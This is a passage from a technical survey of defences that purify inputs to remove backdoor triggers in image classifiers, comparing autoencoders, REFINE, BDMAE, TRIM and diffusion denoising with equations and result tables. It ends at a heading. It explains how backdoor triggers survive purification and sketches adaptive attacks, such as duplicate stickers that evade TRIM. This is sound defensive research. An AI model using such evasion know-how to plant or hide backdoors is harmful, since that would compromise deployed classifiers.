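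*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) tested DeepSweep's affine transformation alone against an attack that poisons the labels of training images without editing the images. The attack uses a prominent semantic feature as its trigger, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 remained nearly 100%. The test left out DeepSweep's fine-tuning and median filters, so the result is weak evidence about the full defence.

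Changing the model seems to give stronger protection than changing the input alone. In tests of a backdoor that responds to a family of related triggers, *Lilith* (2026) found that input-level defences generally let more attacks succeed but reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Defences that changed the model's internal features suppressed the backdoor more strongly, but often reduced clean accuracy more.

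### Fine-tuning with augmentation but leaving the input alone

If fine-tuning does so much of the work, a defender might skip the transformation at inference. Karim and colleagues take this route with MixUp, an augmentation that blends two clean pictures and their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂,  ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ at 0.8, for example, a deer with a faint truck mixed into it is labeled 80% deer and 20% truck. Their reasoning starts from an ideal remedy, which is to fine-tune on triggered images with their true labels so that the model learns to treat the trigger as harmless variation. The defender can't do this without the trigger. But for a simplified two-class network, they prove that if the trigger is small enough, the training error on MixUp images is an approximate upper bound on the training error in the ideal case, so reducing the MixUp error also limits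 the error on triggered images.

The method gives each neuron a single multiplier of at most 1 and adjusts only these multipliers, which keeps the model close to the original and reduces overfitting. With 1% of the training data, it lowered ASR on CIFAR-10 by an average of 95.6 points over 14 attacks and clean accuracy by only 1.8 points. It took about 28 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 93 to 118 seconds for five competing methods. Even with ten images, one per class, ASR fell to between 5% and 7% on three attacks, although clean accuracy dropped to around 81%. Without MixUp, ASR in that test was between 10% and 13%, so most of the reduction came from adjusting the multipliers.

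Karim and colleagues also measured PA, which they called "label correction rate". It was about 86% for several attacks but only 55.2% for SIG, which uses a striped trigger, even though the ASR for SIG was 0.12%.

Augmentation can also fail when the trigger differs too much from the alterations used in fine-tuning. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) tested this on CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. An existing method, CleanCLIP, fine-tunes on heavily augmented pictures and text. It reduced ASR from 99.2% to 14.5% when the trigger was a patch of random noise, but only from 99.8% to 62.3% when the patch contained coloured stripes. Giving the augmentation more weight did not help. Adding stripes to the augmentations removed a backdoor with blended stripes, but the method still failed against overlaid text. Singh and colleagues instead push the model's internal representations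 away from their poisoned state while preserving its ability to match pictures with captions. This reduced ASR to 42.4% for the striped patch and 0.1% for blended stripes.

Another reason not to rely on fine-tuning alone comes from *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense Through Re-Activation Attack*, which reports that the original backdoors still exist in models repaired after training, even when ASR is low. A traffic-sign experiment by Qiu and colleagues fits this finding. Pruning reduced ASR to 2.0%, but one epoch of further training on clean images raised it to 54.5%.

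## The case for trained reconstruction networks: autoencoders, image translation and REFINE

Repairing a suspect model can leave the backdoor dormant inside it. A defender can instead train a second network to reconstruct every image before classification, without changing the model. Unlike blur and compression, which treat all images alike, a network trained on clean images can learn what such images usually contain. Defenders hope it will reproduce ordinary content and drop whatever it has not learned, including a trigger.

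The oldest version uses an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, turns the image into a short list of numbers, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds a full-sized image from that list. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the reconstruction loss, the average squared difference between each training image xᵢ and its copy f(xᵢ):

E = (1/2n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

Here n is the number of images. The formula contains no class labels, so the defender needs clean pictures but not their correct answers.

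The short list in the middle is the bottleneck. A list of, say, 50 numbers can't record all 784 pixels of a 28×28 picture of a digit, so the network lowers its loss most by using the list for strokes and shapes that recur across the training images. A trigger never appears in those images, so learning to reproduce it would not lower the loss. In *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022), for example, a network trained on handwritten digits fails to reproduce a picture of a shoe. But the bottleneck also drops fine detail that belongs to the object, such as the edges and textures that help a classifier tell a cat from a dog.

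### From digits to photographs

Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, applied this idea to the case of a company that buys a digit classifier from a dishonest vendor. Their trigger was a whole image, a printed 4 instead of a handwritten one. They trained ten backdoored classifiers, one for each possible target label, and printed 4s received the target label 99.2% of the time on average. They then trained an autoencoder with three hidden layers on 60,000 handwritten digits and passed every input through it. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 9.8%, and clean accuracy (CA) fell from 97.8% to 95.4%.

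The purification probably worked despite the remaining 9.8% ASR. If the backdoor had stopped working and all ten classifiers gave a particular printed 4 the same label, that label would be the target of exactly one classifier, so the average ASR would be 10%. Liu and colleagues also found that, after purification, the backdoored classifiers agreed with a clean one on 96.8% of the printed digits. The autoencoder had therefore disabled the backdoor almost completely. However, it did not reliably preserve the content, because some of the rebuilt 4s were too distorted for a person to read. Liu and colleagues do not report poisoned accuracy (PA).

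A small patch on a normal photograph is a harder test. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li and colleagues trained a convolutional autoencoder for CIFAR-10 as a baseline. On VGG-19 with the BadNets square, it cut ASR from 100% to 2.1% and CA from 91.9% to 86.4%. ASR was 1.7% for the translucent square and 2.3% for the label-consistent attack. At this level of accuracy, ordinary errors spread evenly across the wrong classes would produce an ASR of about 1.5%, so the backdoor had little remaining effect.

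Across two models and three attacks, the four-pixel ShrinkPad kept between 1.2 and 3.9 points more clean accuracy than the autoencoder and needed no training. The two defenses had similar ASRs except on the label-consistent attack, where the autoencoder did clearly better.

Other tests show the same gap between digits and photographs. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), which studies triggers that vary in pattern and position, reports that an autoencoder stopped the attack on digits while reducing accuracy by less than 1%, but did worse on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tried a denoising autoencoder, which learns to recover clean images from noisy copies, and found that it removed useful information along with the trigger. A version trained on the actual trigger, using its known pattern and location, mostly did even worse.

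### Copying a trigger the network has never seen

A wider bottleneck would preserve more of each photograph, but it would also preserve more of anything added to it, including a backdoor trigger. In the extreme case, the autoencoder would reproduce every input exactly and remove no triggers.

Researchers who use autoencoders to detect abnormal images also face this problem. They flag images with a large reconstruction error, whereas a purifier relies on the same error to damage the trigger. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) shows an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits that also reproduces plain black images and characters from other alphabets. The network had learned to draw strokes in general, so it could draw unfamiliar letters too. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues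 (2018) explain that such failures can occur when the encoder places an unfamiliar image far from all the training images but still in a region from which the decoder rebuilds it well.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) reports that whether this happened depended on the random starting values, and that unwanted reconstruction sometimes disappeared after one pass through the data and returned after the next. A defender who has no example of the trigger can't check whether the trained autoencoder will reproduce it.

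### Redrawing the picture in another style

If faithful copying is the danger, the network can change the picture's appearance on purpose. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava (2020), in *ConFoc*, separate the content of a picture, meaning its shapes, from its style, meaning its colours and textures. They start from random pixels and adjust them to minimise

L = λ · MSE(Fⱼ(x), Fⱼ(x′)) + Σᵢ MSE(G(Fᵢ(b)), G(Fᵢ(x′)))

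Here x is the original image, b is the picture that supplies the style, x′ is the new picture, and MSE is the mean squared difference. Fᵢ denotes the features that a standard image network computes in its i-th chosen layer. The first term preserves the shapes in x. In the second term, G multiplies each pair of feature channels and sums the products over all positions, which records which features occur together but not where. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

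Restyling the inputs did not stop the attacks by itself. *ConFoc* also had to retrain the model on a small set of clean pictures in several styles, which taught it to rely on shapes. On traffic signs with a white square, the combination cut ASR from 93.8% to zero and raised PA from 8.4% to 97.7%, with a CA of 97.4%. The retrained model did almost as well without restyled inputs, with a PA of 96.5%. *ConFoc* is thus mainly a way to repair the model, like DeepSweep, and its purifier is optional.

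Ordinary retraining on the same clean traffic signs also reached a PA of 96.5%, so the styles matter mostly when clean data is scarce. In a face-recognition test with a watermark trigger and 1.67% of the original amount of training data, ordinary retraining left ASR at 9.1% and PA at 83.7%, while retraining with styles gave an ASR of 0.1% and a PA of 91.2%. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava also simulated an attacker who restyles the poisoned images with a style that the defender will use, and ASR still fell from 100% to zero. They did not test blended triggers.

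Attackers can use image translation too. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020) describes a trigger made with CycleGAN, a network that gives pictures from one collection the look of another. The attackers used 250 sunset photographs to make the sunset look the trigger. An autoencoder that has learned to reproduce evening light would probably preserve this trigger.

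### Teaching a generator to remove the trigger

Some defenders train a network specifically to remove triggers. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024) describes Februus as covering the region that most influences the prediction and filling the gap with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained to fool a second network that tries to spot fakes. Another approach uses trigger inversion, which estimates the trigger from the model's behaviour. The defender adds the estimated trigger to clean images and trains a generator to remove it.

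The generator can only be as good as the trigger estimate it is trained on. Chen and colleagues, who proposed REFINE, tested an inversion method called BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10. It reduced ASR to 5.6% for BadNets and 4.4% for WaNet, but only to 61.5% for a blended picture of Hello Kitty and 88.9% for the label-consistent attack. For the blended trigger, the estimated pattern looked very little like the real one. Inversion can also find a pattern that causes misclassification for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and a generator trained on that pattern may damage the object while leaving the trigger in place.

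### REFINE: changing what the labels mean

REFINE needs no estimate of the trigger and does not try to reproduce the image. Chen and colleagues argue that other purifiers have conflicting aims, because they must change an image enough to disable the trigger but keep it similar enough for the model to give it the same label as before. The second aim exists only because each label's meaning is fixed. If the defender redefines the labels, the purifier can change the image much more.

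They support this argument with a theorem:

E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

The left side is the average change in the model's output probabilities when the purifier turns x into x̃. K is the number of classes, α depends on the purifier, and W₁ measures how far the distribution of the model's internal features moves, from μ to μ̃. A purifier that barely moves the features could therefore barely change the predictions, so triggered images would keep the target label.

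The theorem is false as stated. If a collection has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, a purifier that swaps each cat picture with a dog picture leaves the collection as a whole unchanged, so W₁ is zero, but the predictions change. A weaker version holds for single images, where a very small change in an image's features causes only a very small change in its output probabilities. That is enough to motivate REFINE, but the case for the method has to come from the experiments.

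REFINE works in four steps:

1. The defender picks a random mapping that gives every output of the model a new meaning. In one run, the model's "airplane" came to mean "cat" and its "deer" came to mean "frog".
2. The defender runs the suspect model on unlabelled clean pictures and treats its predictions as the correct labels.
3. The defender trains a U-Net, an encoder-decoder network with extra links that carry fine detail past the bottleneck, to transform the pictures. The suspect model itself stays frozen. A cat picture must now become something that the model classifies as "airplane".
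4. At test time, each picture passes through the U-Net, the suspect model and the mapping.

If the U-Net copied a picture of a cat unchanged, the classifier would output "cat", which stood for "ship" in that run, and the loss would be high, so copying is no longer an easy solution. A person can't recognise anything in the transformed pictures, so they are useful only as input to this classifier.

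The training loss is L = L_ce + λL_sup. The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss, −(1/N) Σ ȳᵢ log yᵢ, which is low when the remapped probabilities yᵢ favour the label ȳᵢ from step 2. The second is a contrastive loss. For each transformed picture x̃ᵢ, it averages the following over the other pictures x̃ₚ of the same class:

−log [exp(x̃ᵢ·x̃ₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(x̃ᵢ·x̃ₐ/τ)]

The sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch, and the constant τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Without it, clean accuracy was 0.2 to 2.3 points lower.

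Chen and colleagues tested REFINE against seven attacks on a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, ASR was between 0.8% and 1.7%, and CA was between 89.9% and 91.0%, at most three points below the undefended models. On 50 ImageNet classes, ASR never exceeded 2.7%, and CA rose slightly for three attacks and fell for the other four, by up to 4.5 points. REFINE also worked against BATT, an attack that uses a rotation of the whole image as its trigger. It cut BATT's ASR to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and 2.7% on ImageNet, while ShrinkPad, a masked autoencoder and a diffusion-based purifier all left it above 98% on both datasets.

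### Did REFINE remove the triggers?

These ASR figures may overstate how well the method works. If a trigger passes through the U-Net intact and the model returns the attacker's target, "deer", the mapping turns this into "frog". The attack then counts as a failure, although the picture still has the wrong label. Low ASR is therefore weak evidence that REFINE recovers true labels, and the paper reports no PA. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the paper shows that transformed pictures look much the same with and without the trigger, and that their internal features overlap. It reports no such check for the other six attacks.

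An experiment without the remapping is more informative about reconstruction networks in general. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | No defence, CA | ASR | U-Net without remapping, CA | ASR | Full REFINE, CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.7 | 100 | 91.2 | 70.8 | 90.9 | 0.7 |
| Blended | 91.1 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 75.3 | 90.7 | 0.5 |
| WaNet | 91.1 | 100 | 91.0 | 99.5 | 90.5 | 0.9 |
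| PhysicalBA | 93.6 | 100 | 92.9 | 1.6 | 90.9 | 1.4 |
| BATT | 92.4 | 99.9 | 91.7 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 2.0 |
| Label-consistent | 92.3 | 99.7 | 91.9 | 69.2 | 90.6 | 1.3 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 90.5 | 100 | 89.8 | 62.9 | 90.2 | 0.3 |

The U-Net was trained only on clean images, yet it let most attacks through for six of the seven triggers. This is direct evidence against the assumption that a network drops whatever it has not learned. The paper does not explain why PhysicalBA was the exception. The U-Net kept almost all of the clean accuracy, while the autoencoder that Li and colleagues tested stopped the BadNets square but lowered clean accuracy by more than five points. The table does not show how much of the drop in the last column comes from lost triggers and how much from renamed labels.

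Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker knows the whole method. The attacker fine-tunes the backdoored model together with a simulated U-Net and a random mapping, so that the REFINE loss is already low and the defender's training has little left to change. REFINE still reduced ASR to 1.0% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on ImageNet, probably because the defender chooses a different mapping. The attack also cut the undefended model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7% to 84.5%, which a buyer might notice. The attacker did not train the trigger to survive a U-Net, and the researchers concede that a better adaptive attack may exist.

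### The need for clean data from the task

Every network in this family needs clean pictures of the kind the model will classify. Yu and colleagues object that black-box users rarely have them. REFINE's main experiments assume unlabelled data from the same distribution as the training set, and its accuracy depends heavily on the amount. Under the BadNets attack, CA was 91.2% with as many pictures as the full CIFAR-10 training set, 87.8% with 40% of that number, 83.9% with 20%, and 78.0% in a separate run with 10%. ASR stayed below 3% throughout.

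Images from another dataset can help. With CINIC-10, which has the same ten categories as CIFAR-10, REFINE reached a CA of 88.4% and an ASR of 1.4%. But CINIC-10 combines the CIFAR-10 images with others from ImageNet, so this was an easy test unless the experimenters left out the CIFAR-10 images.

Training the U-Net also requires access to the model's parameters. For a black-box model, Chen and colleagues first train a surrogate to imitate its output probabilities on clean images, then train the U-Net on the surrogate. This would not work for a service that returns only labels. In the black-box test, CA was between 87.4% and 89.8%, and ASR was at most 3.7%. For WaNet, ASR was 0.04%, although evenly spread errors would produce about 1.4%. Errors are rarely spread so evenly, but a trigger that still works would produce the same result if its target label had been renamed.

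A defender with enough clean data to train a surrogate could often have used it in place of the suspect model, without purifying any inputs. Before any purification, the surrogates had a CA of at least 90.4%, and for every attack their CA was higher than REFINE achieved on the black-box model. Their ASR was already at or below 4.3% for six of the seven attacks, since they had learned from clean pictures only. WaNet was the exception, with an ASR of 99.8% on the surrogate.

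## The case for finding the trigger and restoring only that region

A 3×3 trigger covers nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, yet blurring, shrinking or reconstructing the picture changes the other 1,015 as well, and those changes lower clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues argue for replacing only the pixels that may hold a trigger and leaving the rest alone. A clean picture should then stay almost the same, which matters most in tasks such as face recognition that depend on small details. (DiffPure, which regenerates the whole picture with a diffusion model, altered facial features in their tests.)

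The defender has to find the trigger without knowing what it looks like. Februus finds the most influential region with a saliency map, but computing the map requires the model's parameters. A black-box defender can instead cover part of the image and check whether the label changes, but there are far too many parts to try when the trigger's size and shape are unknown. PatchCleanser, a defence against adversarial patches, limits the search to small rectangles. With small square triggers on CIFAR-10, it left the attack success rate (ASR) at 55.0%. A variant cut ASR to 1.9% but lowered clean accuracy (CA) from 93.3% to 57.6%.

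### Masked autoencoders

Sun and colleagues call their method BDMAE, for Blind Defense with Masked AutoEncoder. The masked autoencoder comes from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), in which He, Chen and colleagues trained a network to fill in the hidden parts of photographs. They divided each 224×224 picture into a 14×14 grid of 196 square tiles, which they call patches, and hid a random 75% of them. The encoder processes only the 49 visible tiles. The decoder receives the encoded tiles and a placeholder marking the position of each hidden one, and predicts the missing pixels. Training minimises the mean squared error on the hidden tiles only.

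They hide so much because neighbouring parts of a photograph are often alike. If only a few tiles were missing, the network could fill each one by extending the lines and textures around it. With three quarters missing, it has to learn what whole objects and scenes look like. The restored pictures are plausible but can differ from the originals.

Ordinary autoencoders receive the trigger as part of their input and may reproduce it. A masked autoencoder doesn't receive the masked tiles, so if they cover the whole trigger, it cannot copy the trigger and instead fills the gap based on the surrounding image. Pretrained masked autoencoders are public, so the defender needs no images from the classifier's task.

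### How BDMAE locates a trigger

BDMAE enlarges a small image to 224×224 and draws 25 random masks, in five groups of five, that each hide 75% of the tiles. The masked autoencoder fills in the hidden tiles and leaves the visible ones unchanged, and the suspect model labels each restored image. BDMAE then uses these 25 restorations to compute two scores for every tile.

The image score compares the picture with its restorations:

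S_image = (1/5) Σₒ [1 − SSIM(x, x̃ₒ)]

Here x is the original image and x̃ₒ is a composite of the restored tiles from group o. The composite contains no original pixels, because the defender chooses masks so that each group hides every tile at least once. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows. It is 1 for identical windows and close to 0 for unrelated ones. BDMAE shrinks the resulting map to 14×14, one value per tile. A tile that contains a trigger should score high, because its restoration looks different from the original.

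The label score uses only the model's answers:

S_label = (1/25) Σ m · [label changed]

The mask m is 1 for a hidden tile and 0 for a visible one, and the bracket is 1 if the label differs from the original picture's label. A tile's score is therefore the share of masks that hid the tile and changed the label.

A worked example shows why the label score suits small triggers. Suppose that the label changes exactly when a mask hides the whole trigger. On a CIFAR-10 picture each tile is about 2.3 pixels wide, so a 2×2 trigger in the corner fits inside one tile. A random mask hides that tile with probability 0.75, which is also its expected score. Any other tile has an expected score of 0.56, the probability that a mask hides both. A 3×3 trigger in the corner touches four tiles, and the probability that one mask hides all four is

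(147/196) × (146/195) × (145/194) × (144/193) ≈ 0.31

The trigger's tiles now have an expected score of 0.31, and the others 0.23. With only 25 masks, random variation can easily obscure a gap that small. If the masks were independent, about 24 of the 192 clean tiles would tie with the trigger, compared with about one when the trigger is 2×2. A 6×6 square touches nine tiles, and only 7% of masks would hide all nine.

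Sun and colleagues found the same pattern. The label score alone cut the attack success rate of a one-pixel coloured trigger to 0.5%, while the image score alone left it at 20.0%, because a single pixel hardly affects structural similarity. The label score became less effective as they enlarged a checkerboard trigger.

Both scores are noisy at this stage, so BDMAE refines each of them in ten rounds:

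1. Take the L tiles with the highest scores. For the image score, L is the number of tiles that score at least 0.2. For the label score, L is the sum of all the scores.
2. Select half of these tiles, starting with the highest. At each step, add the tile with the largest value of (S + 0.5 · [next to a selected tile]) × σ, where σ is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Restore the selected tiles and query the model. If the label changes, raise their scores by 0.05 and lower those of the unselected half by the same amount. If it doesn't, do the reverse.

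Tiles next to a selected tile get a bonus because most triggers are connected shapes. With the bonus, a tile that scores 0.3 is ranked as if it scored 0.8. The refinement also concentrates on the parts of the image that control the label. In one example, the trigger was a red curve and a blue curve drawn across a picture of a dog. BDMAE removed only the red curve, and the model recognised the dog.

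Finally, BDMAE averages the two scores and applies five thresholds from 0.6 down to 0.4. For each threshold, the masked autoencoder restores the tiles that reach it. BDMAE then averages these restorations to produce the purified picture, keeping the original pixels everywhere else. If more than a quarter of the tiles reach the lowest threshold, BDMAE raises all five until no more than a quarter do. One picture takes 47 queries: one for the original, 25 for the random masks, 20 for the refinement and one for the result.

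### Results on patch triggers

The original 2023 tests used square triggers one to three pixels wide, plus 15×15 icons on larger pictures. The results below are for MAE-Large, the larger of the two masked autoencoders that Sun and colleagues tried. All figures are percentages, and PA is poisoned accuracy.

| Pictures | No defence, CA | PA | BDMAE, CA | PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 0.9 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
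| GTSRB | 98.5 | 1.4 | 98.4 | 96.0 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5 | 9.7 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0 | 0.5 | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3 | 0.2 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, BDMAE recovered nearly all the true labels and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On 100 ImageNet classes, however, it lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points, although the paper's introduction says that the method works "without compromising clean images". With the smaller masked autoencoder, clean accuracy on these classes fell to 59.0%. Purification with MAE-Large also lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor, from 82.7% to 69.8% on the same classes.

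With 50 and 100 classes, the model was more accurate on triggered pictures than on clean ones. A likely reason is that the search has an actual trigger to find in a triggered picture. When there are many similar classes, hiding part of the object in a clean picture can also change the label, and BDMAE may then replace that part.

The image score seems to lower accuracy on detailed photographs, because their restorations differ from the originals even where there is no trigger. Against one icon trigger on 100 classes, CA was 73.2% with the label score alone and 69.4% with the full method, while PA was 76.3% and 71.4%. The image score alone left ASR at 31.8%. A defender who knew this would drop the image score for large photographs, but BDMAE has to use the same settings everywhere because the defender has no images to tune it on.

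Less compact triggers were harder to remove. Against the input-aware attack, which draws different coloured curves on each CIFAR-10 picture, BDMAE with MAE-Large reached a PA of 80.0% and an ASR of 13.0%. ShrinkPad at its stronger setting had a similar PA, 80.6%, and a lower ASR, 7.1%. Against a faint 15×15 square of noise in the corner of ImageNet pictures, ShrinkPad at its weaker setting reached a PA of 83.3%, compared with 73.1% for BDMAE.

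### Triggers that cover the whole picture

Sun and colleagues use the name "Blended" for the attack with the faint corner square. They did not test a pattern mixed into the whole picture, and they list such triggers as a limitation. Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) ran that test on CIFAR-10 with BDMAE's official code in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*. BDMAE cut the attack success rate from 99.98% to 1.12% for a patch trigger, but only from 99.96% to 99.88% for a blended one. Shi and colleagues explain that BDMAE has no suitable region to mask when the trigger is spread across the picture.

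The method's design makes it hard to remove a trigger that covers the whole image. Each random mask leaves a quarter of the image visible, including part of the trigger, so the label may never change. The final step replaces at most a quarter of the tiles, so at least three quarters of the trigger remains. If the trigger is a regular pattern, such as stripes, the masked autoencoder might also continue it into the masked areas.

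Results on whole-image triggers vary widely. Yu and colleagues later measured ASRs of 30.51% for blended noise, 57.27% for WaNet's warp and 97.00% for a faint cartoon, compared with 0.66% for a patch. They also found that BDMAE's output usually resembled its input more closely than any other purifier's did, so when BDMAE misses the trigger, it preserves the trigger along with the rest of the image.

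Other defences share this problem with BDMAE. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), blended, distributed and sample-specific triggers often get past defences that assume a local, reusable patch. These defences can also raise false alarms on legitimate but unusual pictures.

### TRIM: removing one region at a time

In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy try to cover more kinds of trigger with a method called TRIM (Trigger Removal by Identifying Manipulated Regions). TRIM replaces the fixed grid with regions that follow the outlines in the picture, and it tests them one by one:

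1. The Segment Anything Model, a public network that outlines objects and parts of objects, divides the picture into regions. TRIM drops very small regions and merges those that mostly overlap.
2. TRIM skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, because it is probably the main object or the background.
3. It replaces each remaining region in turn, leaving the rest of the picture as it was. In small pictures, each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of known pixels nearby. In large ones, the image generator Stable Diffusion fills the gap.
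4. It queries the suspect model after each replacement and flags the region if the label changes.
5. It joins all the flagged regions into one mask and replaces them together in the original picture.

In one example, the model labelled a photograph of a cassette player with a yellow square in the corner as "tench", a kind of fish. Replacing the yellow square changed the label to "cassette player", while replacing the player's door, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper or the base of a monitor did not change it.

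The main tests used a ResNet-50 classifier. These are the CIFAR-10 results, in percent.

| Attack | No defence, CA | ASR | TRIM, CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3 | 97.2 | 87.2 | 3.3 |
| "Blended" | 91.0 | 100 | 87.9 | 6.1 |
| Physical | 93.7 | 100 | 84.5 | 4.7 |
| Label-consistent | 92.0 | 99.0 | 82.5 | 1.2 |
| Dynamic (varying pattern and position) | 91.4 | 93.5 | 87.0 | 3.6 |
| Two separate triggers | 89.7 | 91.6 | 84.1 | 3.5 |
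| Distributed (several scattered parts) | 86.5 | 88.2 | 84.6 | 2.0 |
| Input-aware | 90.6 | 98.1 | 86.0 | 16.3 |

TRIM handled scattered triggers well, because removing some of their parts was often enough to change the label. Input-aware triggers were the hardest for TRIM, as they had been for BDMAE. With larger 7×7 triggers, the attack success rate averaged 1.1% over three attacks.

The most encouraging result is for VSSC, an attack that uses visible, meaningful objects as triggers. On ten ImageNet classes, TRIM cut the attack success rate from 91.6% to 5.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.7%. TRIM tests how each region affects the label, so it can detect trigger objects that a purifier would probably leave alone if it only removed whatever looked out of place.

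TRIM cut the average attack success rate of the first five attacks in the table from 78.5% to 5.1% on the ten ImageNet classes. One of the five, the dynamic attack, succeeded only 10.5% of the time before any defence, so its backdoor probably never formed.

The paper describes the triggers in this comparison as 3×3 pixels, so the "Blended" trigger was presumably a translucent square, and its row doesn't show that TRIM removes whole-image triggers. TRIM replaces one region at a time and skips the largest, so it can't remove a pattern that covers the whole image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also did not test warping triggers such as WaNet's or compare TRIM with BDMAE, the closest earlier method.

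Some of the reported success rates are also hard to interpret. In the tests of untargeted attacks, where the attacker wants any wrong label, the paper counts every incorrect prediction as a success. TRIM's ASR for BadNets was 2.3%, which would mean that the model labeled 97.7% of triggered pictures correctly. But after purification the model labeled only 76.2% of clean pictures correctly, so the ASR must measure something narrower. The paper's tables don't include PA, which would show how often TRIM recovers the true label.

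### What TRIM costs on clean pictures

TRIM lowered clean accuracy by an average of six points on CIFAR-10, although it leaves most pixels unchanged. On a clean image, it treats any small region whose removal changes the label as a suspected trigger and removes it permanently, so a single false alarm can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. BDMAE uses many queries before it replaces a tile, which may be why it lowered clean accuracy by less than a point on the same dataset, though on different models.

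The size limit is meant to protect the main object, and the results depend heavily on such settings. In a test with a 24×24 patch on ImageNet images, the undefended model had a clean accuracy of 79.1%. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy made 15% of candidate regions eligible for purification, clean accuracy was 78.5% and the attack success rate was 3.6%. At 50%, clean accuracy fell to 38.2% and the attack success rate rose to 12.1%.

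To save time, TRIM also remembers the regions it has already tested. A separate network turns each region into a list of features z, and TRIM compares it with stored regions using

κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) = exp(−γ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)

The value is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they differ, at a rate set by γ. If it exceeds 0.9, TRIM reuses the earlier result. After 1,000 pictures, only 10.2% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 27.7% on ImageNet still needed a test replacement. This saves time because one Stable Diffusion replacement takes about 5.9 seconds, and an ImageNet picture has around 50 regions.

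Reusing verdicts can spread one false alarm to similar regions in later pictures. In the same series of tests, lowering the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced CA from 73.1% to 24.9%.

### When one of several triggers dominates

TRIM can miss a trigger when a picture contains more than one. If a dominant trigger determines the label, removing a weaker one does not change the label, so TRIM does not flag the weaker one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this limit but expect TRIM's memory to help over time, since TRIM can recognise a dominant trigger it has already caught and concentrate on the other regions. The memory does not help with the first picture that contains a given dominant trigger, or with triggers that never repeat.

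The same logic suggests a simple adaptive attack, which they did not test. Suppose a stop sign carries two identical stickers, either of which is enough to make the model predict "speed limit". Removing either sticker would leave the prediction unchanged because the other would still trigger it, so TRIM would flag neither. The low ASR in the two-trigger test suggests that one trigger usually dominated there. BDMAE is less vulnerable to this attack because it hides many tiles at once. If each sticker fitted inside one tile, a random mask would hide both with probability 0.56.

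### Local repair as a first stage

In *BDFirewall*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use local repair for patch triggers and other stages for other kinds of trigger. For the local repair, they paste random shapes and patterns onto clean pictures, then train one network to mark the untouched pixels and another to fill in the rest. This method finds patches by their appearance, without querying the suspect model. They consider it ineffective against blended triggers, so a second stage estimates a faint overlay and subtracts it from the whole picture. A third stage adds light noise and removes it with a diffusion model, to disrupt triggers that people can barely see.

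BDFirewall has to run its patch stage first, because changes to the whole image would blur the sharp local differences that reveal a patch. It also needs a small set of clean images representative of the task, which neither BDMAE nor TRIM requires.

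## The case for adding noise and denoising with a diffusion model

Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model is only the last stage of BDFirewall, but other defences consist almost entirely of this step. Noise can cover a trigger of any shape in any place, so the defender doesn't have to find the trigger first. The diffusion model then rebuilds the image from what remains visible. Because it was trained on clean images, it should restore an object such as a deer or a stop sign without the trigger.

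### The forward and reverse processes

The forward process turns a picture into pure noise by adding a little random noise at each of many steps, often 1,000. One formula gives the result after any number of steps:

x_t = √ā · x₀ + √(1 − ā) · e

Here x₀ is the original picture, x_t is the picture after t steps, and e is random noise with a variance of 1. The number ā is the share of the signal's variance that remains. Each step s adds noise with variance β_s, and ā is the product of the factors (1 − β_s) up to step t, so it starts at 1 and falls towards 0. At ā = 0.9, every pixel value shrinks by about 5% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1.

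The reverse process needs a neural network. During training, the network receives noisy copies of clean pictures and learns to predict the noise in them. To go back one step, the sampler subtracts part of the predicted noise ê and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise z:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t ê / √(1 − ā)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z

The constant σ_t sets the strength of the fresh noise. Starting the sampler from pure noise produces a new picture. A purifier instead starts from a partly noisy copy of the input, so the result resembles the input.

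### DiffPure

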